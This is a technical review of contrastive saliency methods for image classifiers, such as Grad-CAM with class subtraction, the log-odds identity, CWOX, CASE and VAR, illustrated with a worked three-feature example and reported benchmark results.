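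Oh and Noh address the shift problem by copying the network's output layer, training the copy to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and drawing the map from the copy instead of subtracting a competitor's map. To test the maps, they multiplied each image by its own map and measured how far the class's confidence fell. For Grad-CAM with a VGG-16 network on a dataset of car models, the average fall was 56.10 per cent with the original layer and 9.96 per cent with the copy. For CAM, an older, related method, the fall grew from 31.45 to 43.58 per cent. A map from the copy also explains the copy's scores rather than those of the original layer, which made the decision.

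### Three subtractions

Write φ(c) for the attribution map of class c's logit and a for the winning class. There are three common ways to subtract the competition:

- Runner-up: φ(a) − φ(b), where b is the runner-up.
- Mean: φ(a) minus the average of φ(j) over all other classes j.
- Weighted: φ(a) − Σ α(j) φ(j), where α(j) = exp z(j) / Σₖ exp z(k), and both sums leave out a.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed the weighted version as a general scheme for methods that pass a signal backwards through a network. The weight α(j) equals p(j) / (1 − p(a)), which is class j's share of the probability not assigned to the winning class. In each of the three versions, the subtracted weights add up to 1, so any term common to all the logits cancels.

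In the three-feature example, the weights on B and C are 0.73 and 0.27, and the contributions are:

| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A alone | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Runner-up subtracted | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean subtracted | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weighted sum subtracted | 1.61 | 0.39 | −0.73 | 1.27 |

The weighted row averages A's two margins, with weight 0.73 on the margin over B and 0.27 on the margin over C. Feature 1 doesn't affect A's lead over B but adds 6 to its lead over C, so its weighted value is 1.61. Feature 2 adds 2 to the lead over B and subtracts 4 from the lead over C, and these nearly cancel after weighting. Feature 3 subtracts 1 from the lead over B and doesn't affect the lead over C, so its weighted value is −0.73. The mean map weights both margins equally, which makes feature 2 negative.

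Mean subtraction is the oldest of the three among the works discussed here. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed the attribution method DeepLIFT, justified it in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) on the grounds that a unit with the same weight in every class has no effect after softmax, so its contribution ought to be zero. Subtracting the mean ensures this, but with many classes it changes little else. Wang and Wang found that on a dataset of 200 bird species the mean-subtracted Grad-CAM map looked almost the same as the ordinary one. They explain that the other classes' maps are divided by 199, and that positive and negative maps cancel when summed. The training argument above leads to the same result, because if the average weight vector is close to zero, there is hardly anything to subtract.

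Subtracting one competitor's map avoids this dilution. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje tested this on handwritten digits in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). For each image, they subtracted the map of a chosen target digit from the map of the true digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to a fifth of the image, and measured how much the margin between the two digits changed. Erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8, for instance, can turn it into a 3. The margin changed most when the maps came from DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input performed similarly to each other, and guided backpropagation did poorly. Digits suit this test unusually well because erased pixels become ordinary background and the image still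 looks like handwriting.

A runner-up map compares only the two most probable classes, so it gives no information about a third. Wang and Wang show that when each of these two classes is explained against the other, the maps are exact negatives, so the second adds no information. In one of their bird photographs, the bird's head supported both the most probable class, the groove-billed ani, and the third most probable, the shiny cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head supported the cowbird more strongly, which the runner-up map could not show. A user interested in a particular confusion can choose the relevant class as the competitor instead.

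### The weighted subtraction explains the log-odds

The softmax weights may look like one reasonable choice among many, but they follow from asking what raises the winner's log-odds. Write p for the winner's probability. The winner's probability and the total probability of the other classes have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so it cancels in their ratio:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) = z(a) − log Σⱼ exp z(j), with the sum over all j except a

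Now take the gradient. The first term gives ∇z(a). The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum, so the second term gives Σⱼ exp z(j) ∇z(j) divided by Σₖ exp z(k). The factors in front of the gradients are the weights α(j), and therefore

∇log-odds = ∇z(a) − Σⱼ α(j) ∇z(j)

This is the weighted subtraction of gradient maps. To connect it to the probability, differentiate log(p / (1 − p)) with respect to p, which gives 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule,

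∇log-odds = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

In the example, p(1 − p) is about 0.22, and the gradient of A's probability is about (0.18, 0.04, −0.16). Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) gives (0.81, 0.19, −0.73), and multiplying that by the input (2, 2, 1) gives the weighted row of the table.

There is therefore no need to compute a separate map for each of a thousand classes. One backward pass from the probability gives the weighted map up to a positive factor, which rescaling the map for display removes. This relationship also explains why Lerma and Lucas's tampering did not change their probability-based maps.

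The factor does matter when p is close to 1. At p = 0.9999 it shrinks every value about ten-thousandfold, and rounding errors can spoil the result. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities, but for this reason they suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is 1 − p times that of the log-odds. In their example, the Grad-CAM maps from the probability and from its logarithm were barely distinguishable, as expected from the algebra. The maps did differ for a variant that adds up gradients along a path of images, because the factor relating the two gradients changes along the path. Explaining the log-odds directly avoids the small factor and keeps the competitors in the explanation, so it seems the better choice for a very confident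 prediction.

The weights are correct only at the original image. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers A's log-odds by 4.69, compared with 1.61 in the weighted map, because C then becomes the leading competitor and its weight rises from 0.27 to above 0.99. Setting feature 2 to zero lowers the log-odds by 1.69, compared with 0.39 in the map. The map ranks the features correctly here, but its values poorly predict the effect of a large change.

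### Where the identity holds and where it fails

The derivation is for gradients, but it also holds for any method whose map is linear in the gradient at the image, because such a method turns a weighted difference of gradients into the same weighted difference of maps. Wang and Wang list gradient times input, Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, and Linear Approximation, which multiplies each activation in a layer by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) adds XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that averages the gradients differently, again without the ReLU.

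A ReLU breaks the identity because it does not preserve differences. Suppose a region has the value −1 in the winner's map and −3 in the competitor's, so it favours the winner by 2. After a ReLU, both values are zero, and so is their difference. Applying one ReLU after the subtraction does less damage because the positive values are correct, but it sets every region that favours the competitor to zero. Removing a ReLU at the end does not fix guided backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the gradient at every layer. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that this makes the backward pass nonlinear.

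Wang and Wang claim too much about Integrated Gradients. They rely on a proof that Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input for ReLU networks without constant terms when the baseline is black. The proof works because the logits of such a network double when the input doubles, but probabilities and log-odds do not. The three-feature classifier has no constant terms, and subtracting its Integrated Gradients maps with the weights 0.73 and 0.27 gives (1.61, 0.39, −0.73), as before. Applying Integrated Gradients to the log-odds gives (2.28, −0.28, −0.62), so feature 2 changes sign. This happens because B and C are equally strong at the all-zero baseline and B's lead grows gradually along the path, so C counts for more on average than it does at the image. The log-odds values add up to 1.38, the full change from the baseline, while the subtracted maps describe the competition at the image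 itself. Both are defensible, but a user who mistakes one for the other will misread the map.

### Contrastive relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses its own rules instead of the gradient. It starts with the logit z(a) of a class a and passes this amount back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the units above. The resulting maps can be nearly the same for different classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp applied LRP to a picture of a zebra and an elephant and got the same map for both classes, with both animals highlighted. Their contrastive version, CLRP, also passes back a negative amount from the other classes. In one form, the N − 1 other classes split this penalty, each starting with −z(a)/(N − 1), and the maps then separate the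 two animals.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to penalising all the other classes equally, because a class absent from the picture then counts as much as one present in it. They start instead from the gradient of the softmax, which is p(a)(1 − p(a)) for the explained class and −p(a)p(j) for each other class j. These values are proportional to 1 and −α(j), so they were using the softmax weights three years before Wang and Wang's paper.

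They tested their maps on 50,000 ImageNet images by masking a small patch around each map's highest point. Across all five patch sizes, their method lowered the correct class's probability more than LRP or CLRP did, though Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better on the larger patches. The more informative test used maps for the second most probable class, which often belongs to another object in the picture. Their method lowered that class's probability most, ahead of CLRP and Guided Grad-CAM. Masking around the highest point of the ordinary LRP map raised the second class's probability, presumably because that point lay on the main object.

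Even with the softmax weights, this method does not explain the log-odds. An ordinary LRP map distributes a class's whole logit across the features, but Iwana and colleagues start from the weights alone, so each class contributes fractions of its logit rather than amounts. In the three-feature example, the fractions are (0.75, 0.25, 0) for A, (0.86, 0, 0.14) for B and (0, 1, 0) for C. Their weighted difference is (0.12, −0.02, −0.10). Feature 2 has changed sign, and the values add up to zero however far A is ahead. Wang and Wang call this use of the softmax gradient insufficiently justified, and the example supports their criticism. Multiplying each class's starting value by its own logit would restore the weighted subtraction.

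Another option is to treat the log-odds as a soft minimum of the winner's margins, a smooth function that depends mostly on the smallest of them. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) gives a propagation rule for such functions and uses it to explain why a data point belongs to one cluster and not another. Applied to a classifier's margins, the rule divides the log-odds among the competitors in the proportions α(j), so the closest competitors receive most of it and the shares add up to the full log-odds.

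For Grad-CAM, Prabhushankar and colleagues introduced a contrastive variant in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?". As AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) describe it in a tutorial, the method passes back the loss between the predicted class P and the contrast class Q, instead of P's logit. If the loss is cross-entropy with Q as the correct answer, its gradient is

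Σⱼ p(j) (∇z(j) − ∇z(Q))

When P has nearly all the probability, this gradient is close to the gradient of the margin of P over Q. Otherwise, other classes also affect it. For A against B in the example, multiplying the gradient by the input gives (−0.54, 1.87, −0.76). Feature 1 gets a negative value although it does not affect the margin between A and B, because it separates B from C and C still has 9 per cent of the probability. Passing back the logit difference itself avoids this problem.

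### Tests on photographs

Wang and Wang illustrate their scheme with a photograph to which a network assigned a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". They computed a map for the albatross and blurred the regions with negative values, which should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell to 0.013 when they used ordinary Grad-CAM but rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted map. Most of the bird supported both species, but the fulmar more strongly, so keeping the ordinary map's positive regions mainly helped the fulmar.

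They then ran two larger experiments, and Eriksson and colleagues repeated both with their own code. In the first, Wang and Wang used nine convolutional networks and the ImageNet validation images. They changed each pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of a gradient map, which was either the plain logit gradient or one of the three subtractions. Eriksson and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the results at first, because the published formula contained an error and Wang and Wang had used a limit of 0.003 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the 0.001 they reported. The results agreed once both were corrected. Changing the pixels according to the weighted or runner-up map raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy. Using the plain or mean-subtracted map raised the target's logit but did much less for accuracy. This difference between logits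 and accuracy is informative, but the weighted map's success was nearly guaranteed, because the map points in the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. Eriksson and colleagues themselves call such results very expected.

The second experiment used larger changes. Eriksson and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network further on CUB-200, the dataset of 200 bird species, and selected images whose second class had a probability above 0.1. For each map they kept only the positive or only the negative regions and blurred the rest, altering equally many pixels for the ordinary and the weighted map. They recorded the top class's relative probability, meaning its probability divided by the sum for the top two classes, and did the same for the second class. Relative probability depends only on the margin between the two. Before blurring it averaged 0.712 for the top class and 0.288 for the second,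 and Wang and Wang's averages were almost the same. The Grad-CAM results were:

| Class explained | Regions kept | Wang and Wang, ordinary | Wang and Wang, weighted | Eriksson and colleagues, ordinary | Eriksson and colleagues, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top | Negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second | Positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
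| Second | Negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Blurring also destroys information, and a network that can no longer tell two birds apart will give each a relative probability near one half. Movement towards one half is therefore weak evidence that a map is right. With the ordinary map for the second class, keeping the regions that supposedly count against that class raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.402. Lost information alone could be expected to cause a rise of about that size, so the result gives the map little support. The weighted map lowered the probability to 0.199, away from one half. The top class's rise from 0.712 to 0.858 was also away from one half, so it is hard to attribute to blurring.

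When Eriksson and colleagues used black or average-coloured pixels instead of blurring, the weighted Grad-CAM map still scored higher than the ordinary one, with 0.850 and 0.857 against 0.731 and 0.745. The gaps were similar for Linear Approximation and XGrad-CAM. Wang and Wang also tested aircraft, food, flowers and cars. On all five datasets, the weighted Grad-CAM map scored 0.07 to 0.09 higher than the ordinary one for the top class's positive regions.

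The heat maps were harder to reproduce. Eriksson and colleagues found much larger negative areas than the original figures showed, even for ordinary Grad-CAM, and could not trace the cause because the original paper did not describe how the maps were drawn. When they adapted FullGrad, a method that also counts the contributions of a network's constant terms, every value came out negative, and the maps became contrastive only after rescaling. The rescaling, not the network, therefore determines where such a map separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

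### When one class dominates

Both experiments with blurred birds left out images on which the network was confident. Eriksson and colleagues then repeated the test on these images, whose second class had a probability below 0.1. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.979 with the weighted map and 0.981 with the ordinary one. They saw no difference between the heat maps when the second class's probability was close to zero.

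They offer several explanations. On these images, the second class often has a probability below 0.001, much closer to the third class's than to the first's. The weights are then spread over many classes, whose maps largely cancel. In their measurements of 145 classes on 1,000 ImageNet images, gradients also tended to be larger for classes with higher logits. They estimate that a dominant class's map is three to four times as strong as the others, so subtracting the others changes little. Finally, the gradient of the softmax approaches zero as one probability approaches 1.

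The last point cannot explain the similarity, because shrinking the whole map by the same factor does not change its pattern. The cancellation is a better explanation, but it depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, not on how small it is. Suppose the winner has a probability of 0.99. If the runner-up has 0.009 of the remaining 0.01, its weight is 0.9 and the weighted map is close to the runner-up map. If a hundred classes share the 0.01 equally, each has a weight of 0.01 and the result resembles mean subtraction. A cut-off at 0.1 for the second class's probability puts both kinds of image in the same group.

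The test also left little room for an advantage here, because the top class's relative probability was already 0.985 before any blurring and could rise by at most 0.015. It could fall much further, and the weighted map still lowered it more than the ordinary map did. When only negative regions were kept, the relative probability fell to 0.351 with the weighted map and 0.442 with the ordinary one. The gap was larger on the uncertain images, where the values were 0.271 and 0.428.

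Eriksson and colleagues suggest rescaling the maps to equal strength before subtracting them. This would make the competitors more visible, but the result would no longer be the gradient of the log-odds, and a competitor with little influence on the decision could look important. When the network is confidently wrong, subtracting only the correct class's map is simpler. The result explains a margin the user has chosen and does not depend on how the leftover probability is spread among the other classes.

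### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM assumes that each position in a feature map corresponds to the same position in the image. Convolutional networks roughly satisfy this because each layer combines only neighbouring positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between all of them, starting in the first layer. By the late layers, the position that started as the top left patch may mostly carry information from elsewhere in the image.

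Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on photographs of 101 kinds of food and applied Grad-CAM to its late attention layers. Most of the maps, ordinary and weighted, seemed unrelated to the image, and subtracting one map from another cannot help when the maps highlight the wrong regions. The few good maps came from layers the researchers had picked for that image, and the best layer varied between images.

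They had more success with gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces information back to the original patches. It multiplies each layer's attention between patches by the gradient of the chosen output, then multiplies the resulting matrices together across layers. On a plate with pad thai and rice, the map for each class covered the right food, and explaining the probability instead of the logit added detail. On a picture of sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and several others had probabilities around 0.05, the probability and logit maps looked alike.

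The only evidence for this remedy is a few heat maps that match what people see in the pictures, which makes the explanations plausible but does not show that they are faithful to the model. Eriksson and colleagues did not repeat the blurring test on the transformer. The log-odds identity also does not hold for rollout, because rollout multiplies gradients from different layers. Its map for the probability is therefore not a weighted difference of its maps for the logits, and two negative factors can produce a positive value in a region that counts against the class.

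## Choosing competitors and comparing classes at each pixel

A user may want to compare the top class with a competitor other than the runner-up. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of two musical instruments. ResNet-50 assigned it a probability of 0.839 for "cello", 0.081 for "acoustic guitar", 0.036 for "banjo", 0.021 for "violin" and 0.008 for "electric guitar". The runner-up, "acoustic guitar", is a label for the other instrument, so a map of the cello's margin over it mostly shows where the cello is. A user who wants to know why the network called that object a cello needs to compare "cello" with "violin", which ranked fourth.

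Explaining the log-odds doesn't solve this. The two guitars and the banjo hold about 78 per cent of the probability not assigned to the cello, and the violin holds 13 per cent, so the weighted subtraction also mainly reflects the other instrument. Xie and colleagues list earlier work that contrasts the explained class with all other classes, any other class, the second most probable class, a class the user picks, or the label given by a smaller model. Each choice can produce a correct map, but the maps show different comparisons.

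### Grouping the labels for one object

Xie and colleagues' method, CWOX (contrastive whole-output explanation), sorts the top classes into groups that compete for the same object. To find the groups, they ran the network on its training images and recorded the top labels for each image. They treated each list of labels as a short document and used a technique for finding topics in text to group labels that often appear together. One group contained cello and violin, and another contained the guitars and the banjo. Computer mouse and keyboard also formed a group because they often appear in the same picture. Screwdriver and syringe ended up close together, although they are far apart in WordNet, the dictionary-based hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes.

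For a new image, CWOX takes the top five classes, or fewer if those already hold 95 per cent of the probability, and explains them in two steps. It first contrasts each group with the other groups, treating a group G as a single class with the logit

z(G) = log Σ exp z(c), summed over the classes c in G

The difference between two such logits is the log of the ratio of the groups' probabilities, so this step explains the log-odds between groups. CWOX then contrasts each class with the rest of its own group, but only inside the region the first step marked as favouring the group. A ReLU after each subtraction removes evidence against the group or class being explained. In the example, the final map for the cello highlights the bottom of the instrument's body, and the map for the violin highlights the middle of the strings.

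Restricting the second step to that region makes the maps cleaner, but it can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose the photographer's logo from the heron example lowers the stork logit and doesn't change the heron logit. The logo then slightly lowers the logit of the group that contains both birds, so the first step excludes that corner of the picture. The second step therefore cannot show the logo, even if the logo is the only thing that separates the two labels.

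Xie and colleagues tested CWOX on 10,000 ImageNet images with a removal test adapted to contrasts between classes. A lower score means that hiding a map's top pixels more quickly lowers the class's probability and raises that of its competitors. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, the average score was 0.0058 for CWOX, 0.0072 for subtracting all the other top classes in one step, and 0.0075 for plain Grad-CAM. However, the competitors in this test were always the other classes in the same group, and CWOX was the only one of the three methods designed to explain that comparison. Its lead over the one-step method therefore mostly confirms that the choice of competitor matters.

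They also showed 120 students pairs of heat maps and asked them to match each map to its label. Among students taking a machine learning course, those who saw CWOX maps matched 83 per cent correctly, against 57 per cent for an earlier contrastive method and 45 per cent for plain maps. First-year undergraduates scored 75, 51 and 40 per cent. Guessing should give about 50 per cent, so the plain maps did not help. But people can match a map to "ambulance" only if it highlights something they associate with ambulances, such as a red cross. The test therefore measures how distinct and plausible the maps are, and a map that faithfully showed an unexpected cue would have scored badly.

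### Removing what confused classes have in common

CWOX chooses competitors separately for each image. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use a fixed list for each class, namely the three classes with which the network most often confuses it on a validation set. They compute the gradient g of the explained class's logit with respect to the last convolutional layer, and the average gradient h of the three confused classes. Instead of subtracting h, they remove only the part of g that points in the same direction:

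g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

They then multiply g′ by the layer's activations and apply a ReLU to get the map. Because g′ is at right angles to h, a small step along g′ raises the explained class's logit without changing the average logit of the confused classes.

This is close to a margin explanation but not the same. In the three-feature example, with B as the only confused class, g is (3, 1, 0) and h is (3, 0, 1). CASE gives g′ = (0.3, 1, −0.9), and multiplying by the input gives contributions of (0.6, 2, −0.9), compared with (0, 2, −1) for the margin. Unlike subtraction, the projection does not cancel a shift shared by all the logits, so CASE keeps some of the arbitrariness that subtraction was meant to remove. If we again add 5 to every class's weight for feature 2, CASE's contributions become (−0.69, 0.86, −1.11). The largest positive contribution falls by more than half, and feature 1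 now counts against A.

Williamson and colleagues also proposed a class-overlap test. For each image, they drew one map for the most probable class and one for the runner-up, took the top 5 per cent of pixels in each, and measured the share the two sets had in common. A method passes if a statistical test shows the median overlap is below one half. They also hid the top 5 per cent of pixels and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table gives both results for CASE, Grad-CAM and four variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently, on up to 1,000 ImageNet images per network.

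| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass, 0.205 | pass, 0.116 | pass, 0.141 | pass, 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | fail, 0.192 | pass, 0.113 | fail, 0.136 | fail, 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass, 0.187 | pass, 0.124 | fail, 0.140 | pass, 0.102 |
| Ablation-CAM | fail, 0.170 | pass, 0.114 | fail, 0.134 | fail, 0.135 |
| LayerCAM | pass, 0.169 | pass, 0.125 | fail, 0.141 | fail, 0.154 |
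| Score-CAM | pass, 0.206 | pass, 0.125 | pass, 0.135 | fail, 0.147 |

CASE is the only method that passes on all four networks. Every method passes on DenseNet when the maps come from its last convolution, but when Williamson and colleagues took them from the final normalisation layer instead, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Results were similar with one, three, five and ten confused classes.

Passing the overlap test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two maps of random noise would share about 5 per cent of their top pixels and pass easily. Contrastive maps also have an advantage whatever the network does, because if two classes are each other's only competitor, their subtracted maps are exact negatives and have no pixels in common after a ReLU. Failing the test doesn't prove that a map is wrong either, since two logits may depend on the same pixels. In the three-feature example, feature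 1 contributes most to both A's logit and B's, so accurate maps of the two logits would overlap.

The probability drops do test faithfulness, and on this measure CASE and Grad-CAM are statistically indistinguishable on all four networks. On VGG, hiding the pixels chosen by LayerCAM and Score-CAM lowered the probability significantly more than hiding those chosen by CASE. (Williamson and colleagues also count Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but their figures put it well below CASE.) They explain that the regions that distinguish a class are not always the ones whose removal lowers confidence most. This is plausible, because evidence shared by similar classes still raises the probability of each relative to the remaining classes. But they recorded only the predicted class's probability, and checking that CASE finds what separates two classes would also require recording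 the margin between them.

### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a gradient-times-input map for every class and compare the maps at each pixel. They keep a positive score for the explained class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero.

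Comparing scores between maps makes sense only if the maps share a scale. Gupta and Arora rely on the fact that in a ReLU network without constant terms, the gradient-times-input scores for a class add up to its logit. For VGG-19, which has constant terms, they found a roughly linear relation between the summed scores and the logits on a randomly chosen image. They then argue that a pixel that adds to the winning class's logit but adds even more to a losing class's logit is effectively evidence for the losing class.

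That argument fails when there are more than two classes. In the three-feature example, feature 2 contributes 2 to A, nothing to B and 6 to C. Because it contributes most to C, it is dropped from A's map, even though it is the only reason A beats B, the runner-up. Feature 1 contributes 6 to both A and B, and it stays because Gupta and Arora's algorithm keeps ties. The map for A is therefore (6, 0, 0). With ImageNet's thousand classes, a class with almost no probability can cause a pixel to be dropped from the winner's map in the same way.

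Gupta and Arora considered whether competition removes too much. They estimated that if each label concentrates its scores on a fifth of the pixels, two labels will compete for only about 4 per cent of them. But by the same reasoning, about 200 of 1,000 labels would compete for each pixel. They judged by eye that the maps for trained networks were about as good as those from gradient times input, which is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

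### A softmax at each pixel

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, replace this all-or-nothing competition with a softmax. Their framework, VAR, works with any gradient-based attribution method. For a chosen set K of classes, it has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution map H(c) for each class c in K.
2. At each pixel i, turn the classes' scores into shares that add up to 1: M(c, i) = exp(H(c, i)/t) / Σₖ exp(H(k, i)/t), with t = 0.1.
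3. Multiply H(c, i) by M(c, i), and set the result to zero unless M(c, i) exceeds an equal share, 1/|K|, by more than 0.01.

Dividing by t exaggerates the differences between scores before the softmax. The threshold removes pixels that favour no class in particular.

VAR differs from subtraction mainly in how it treats shared evidence. Suppose K contains four classes, and a pixel scores 0.8 for both lynx and cougar and 0.1 for the other two. Subtracting the cougar's map from the lynx's gives zero at that pixel. In VAR, lynx and cougar each get a share of almost 0.5, well above the equal share of 0.25, so the pixel stays in both maps with a value of about 0.4. Walter and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a network may well use features that several related classes share. But whether the pixel stays depends on which classes are in K. If K contains only lynx and cougar, the equal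 share is 0.5, so neither class exceeds it and the pixel disappears, as it does with subtraction.

They suggest three ways to choose K. A user can name the classes, such as the subtypes of a disease that a doctor has to tell apart. K can also consist of the k most probable classes plus the least probable one, or of just the most and the least probable. The last option seems poor for explaining a decision, because the least probable class was never close to being predicted. Its map may still show what is distinctive about the predicted class, but not why that class scored higher than the second most probable one.

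The table applies these methods to class A in the three-feature example, with each feature treated as a pixel.

| Method | Classes compared | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | A, B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| CASE, before its ReLU | A, B | 0.6 | 2 | −0.9 |
| Gupta and Arora | A, B | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gupta and Arora | A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| VAR | A, B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| VAR | A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

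With A and B alone, VAR finds the feature that puts A ahead but drops feature 3, which counts against A. Adding C removes feature 2 and brings back feature 1. The classifier's own softmax would give C a probability of only 0.09, but VAR's softmax doesn't use that probability. It compares the classes' scores at each pixel, whereas the classifier compares their totals. The values in a VAR map therefore do not add up to a margin or a log-odds, so we can't read them as shares of one. *CAPE* (2024) describes a relative of Grad-CAM that changes the network's softmax so that the values of the image regions add up to the predicted probability. This requires training one additional number.

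### The grid-pointing game and the insertion test

Walter and colleagues' largest improvements are in the grid-pointing game, a localisation test that *How to Probe* (2025) traces to Böhle and colleagues (2021). The tester joins photographs of different classes into a grid, computes a map for each class, and measures the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. A map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid scores 0.25. The test needs no hand-drawn outlines and, unlike an ordinary localisation score, penalises methods that produce the same map for every class.

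They also ran an insertion test, which restores a map's top pixels to a blurred image and tracks how quickly the network's confidence in the class recovers. Higher scores are better in both tests. Each cell gives the plain method's score, then its score with VAR.

| Base method | Grid, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Grid, vision transformer | Insertion, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
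| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

On ResNet-50, VAR raises grid scores by 0.16 to 0.54 and insertion scores by 0.01 or 0.02. On the transformer, it raises every grid score but no insertion score. The contrast is sharpest on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, where Guided Grad-CAM's grid score rises from 0.95 to 0.97 while its insertion score falls from 0.62 to 0.51.

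Part of the grid result comes from how Walter and colleagues set up the test. They set K to the four classes in the grid, so VAR used information about which classes were present, which the plain methods don't use. That information doesn't reveal which cell holds which class. If guided backpropagation had produced identical maps for all four classes, every share would have been exactly 0.25 and the VAR maps would have been blank. The score of 0.89 shows that the plain maps differed between classes in the right places, and that VAR made those differences visible. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, where the share of attribution inside the object's outline rose by an average of only 0.04.

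The grid game also assumes that the network's evidence for a class lies in that class's own cell. This is reasonable for a collage of unrelated photographs, but *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) reports a case in which a similar assumption failed. In a task that involved distinguishing cats from another class, the classifiers relied mainly on the features of one class. Maps for the other class still had high localisation scores, but a removal test did not confirm that the highlighted regions mattered.

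Walter and colleagues explain the weak insertion results differently. VAR highlights a mug's handle where a plain map highlights the whole mug, and an insertion test gives higher scores to maps that restore the whole object. They add that the handle better reflects how the network decides, but the insertion scores cannot show that. The test tracks the class's probability, and a network probably needs the body of the mug to rule out hundreds of classes that are not drinking vessels. A map could correctly identify what determines the margin between "coffee mug" and "beer glass" and still restore that probability slowly. The results are therefore equally consistent with VAR being faithful about the contrast and with it merely producing neater maps, and the large rise in the grid score is no reason to prefer the first explanation.

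A few individual pictures are more informative. In one of a zebra and a bison, the network gave "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Hiding the pixels that plain guided backpropagation marked for "bison" lowered this to 0.00, so those pixels included the evidence for the zebra. Hiding the pixels that VAR marked for "bison" left it at 0.97, while hiding those it marked for "zebra" lowered it to 0.01. We would expect this pattern from maps that separate the two classes' evidence. But Walter and colleagues show only three such pictures, and part of the difference may be because the plain map covered more of the image.

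The weaker results on transformers may be due more to the base methods than to the competition between classes. Walter and colleagues note that these methods were not designed for transformers. *DAVE* (2026) proposes an attribution method specifically for transformers, which aims to suppress artefacts that image patches and attention introduce into the maps. A softmax across classes could cancel an artefact that is the same for every class, but not one that varies between classes.

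*Hidden in Plain Sight*, the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two. It argues that maps are unspecific mainly because they explain logits, which agrees with the argument for subtraction. Because the factor of two is a maximum and the benchmarks include the grid game, it does not show whether the maps are more faithful.

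### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with random weights has become a standard test. The tester usually randomises the network one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input, and compares the maps before and after. A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned cannot be showing what the network learned. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) groups this test with checks for basic properties that any attribution method must have, separately from tests of localisation and of the model's behaviour.

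Maps based on competition do very well on randomisation tests. When Gupta and Arora randomised only the last layer of VGG-19, their map of a bird went almost blank, while the gradient-times-input map still showed the bird after they had randomised several blocks of layers. They also trained a network on digits with shuffled labels. The map without competition still showed the shape of a 3, and adding competition removed it.

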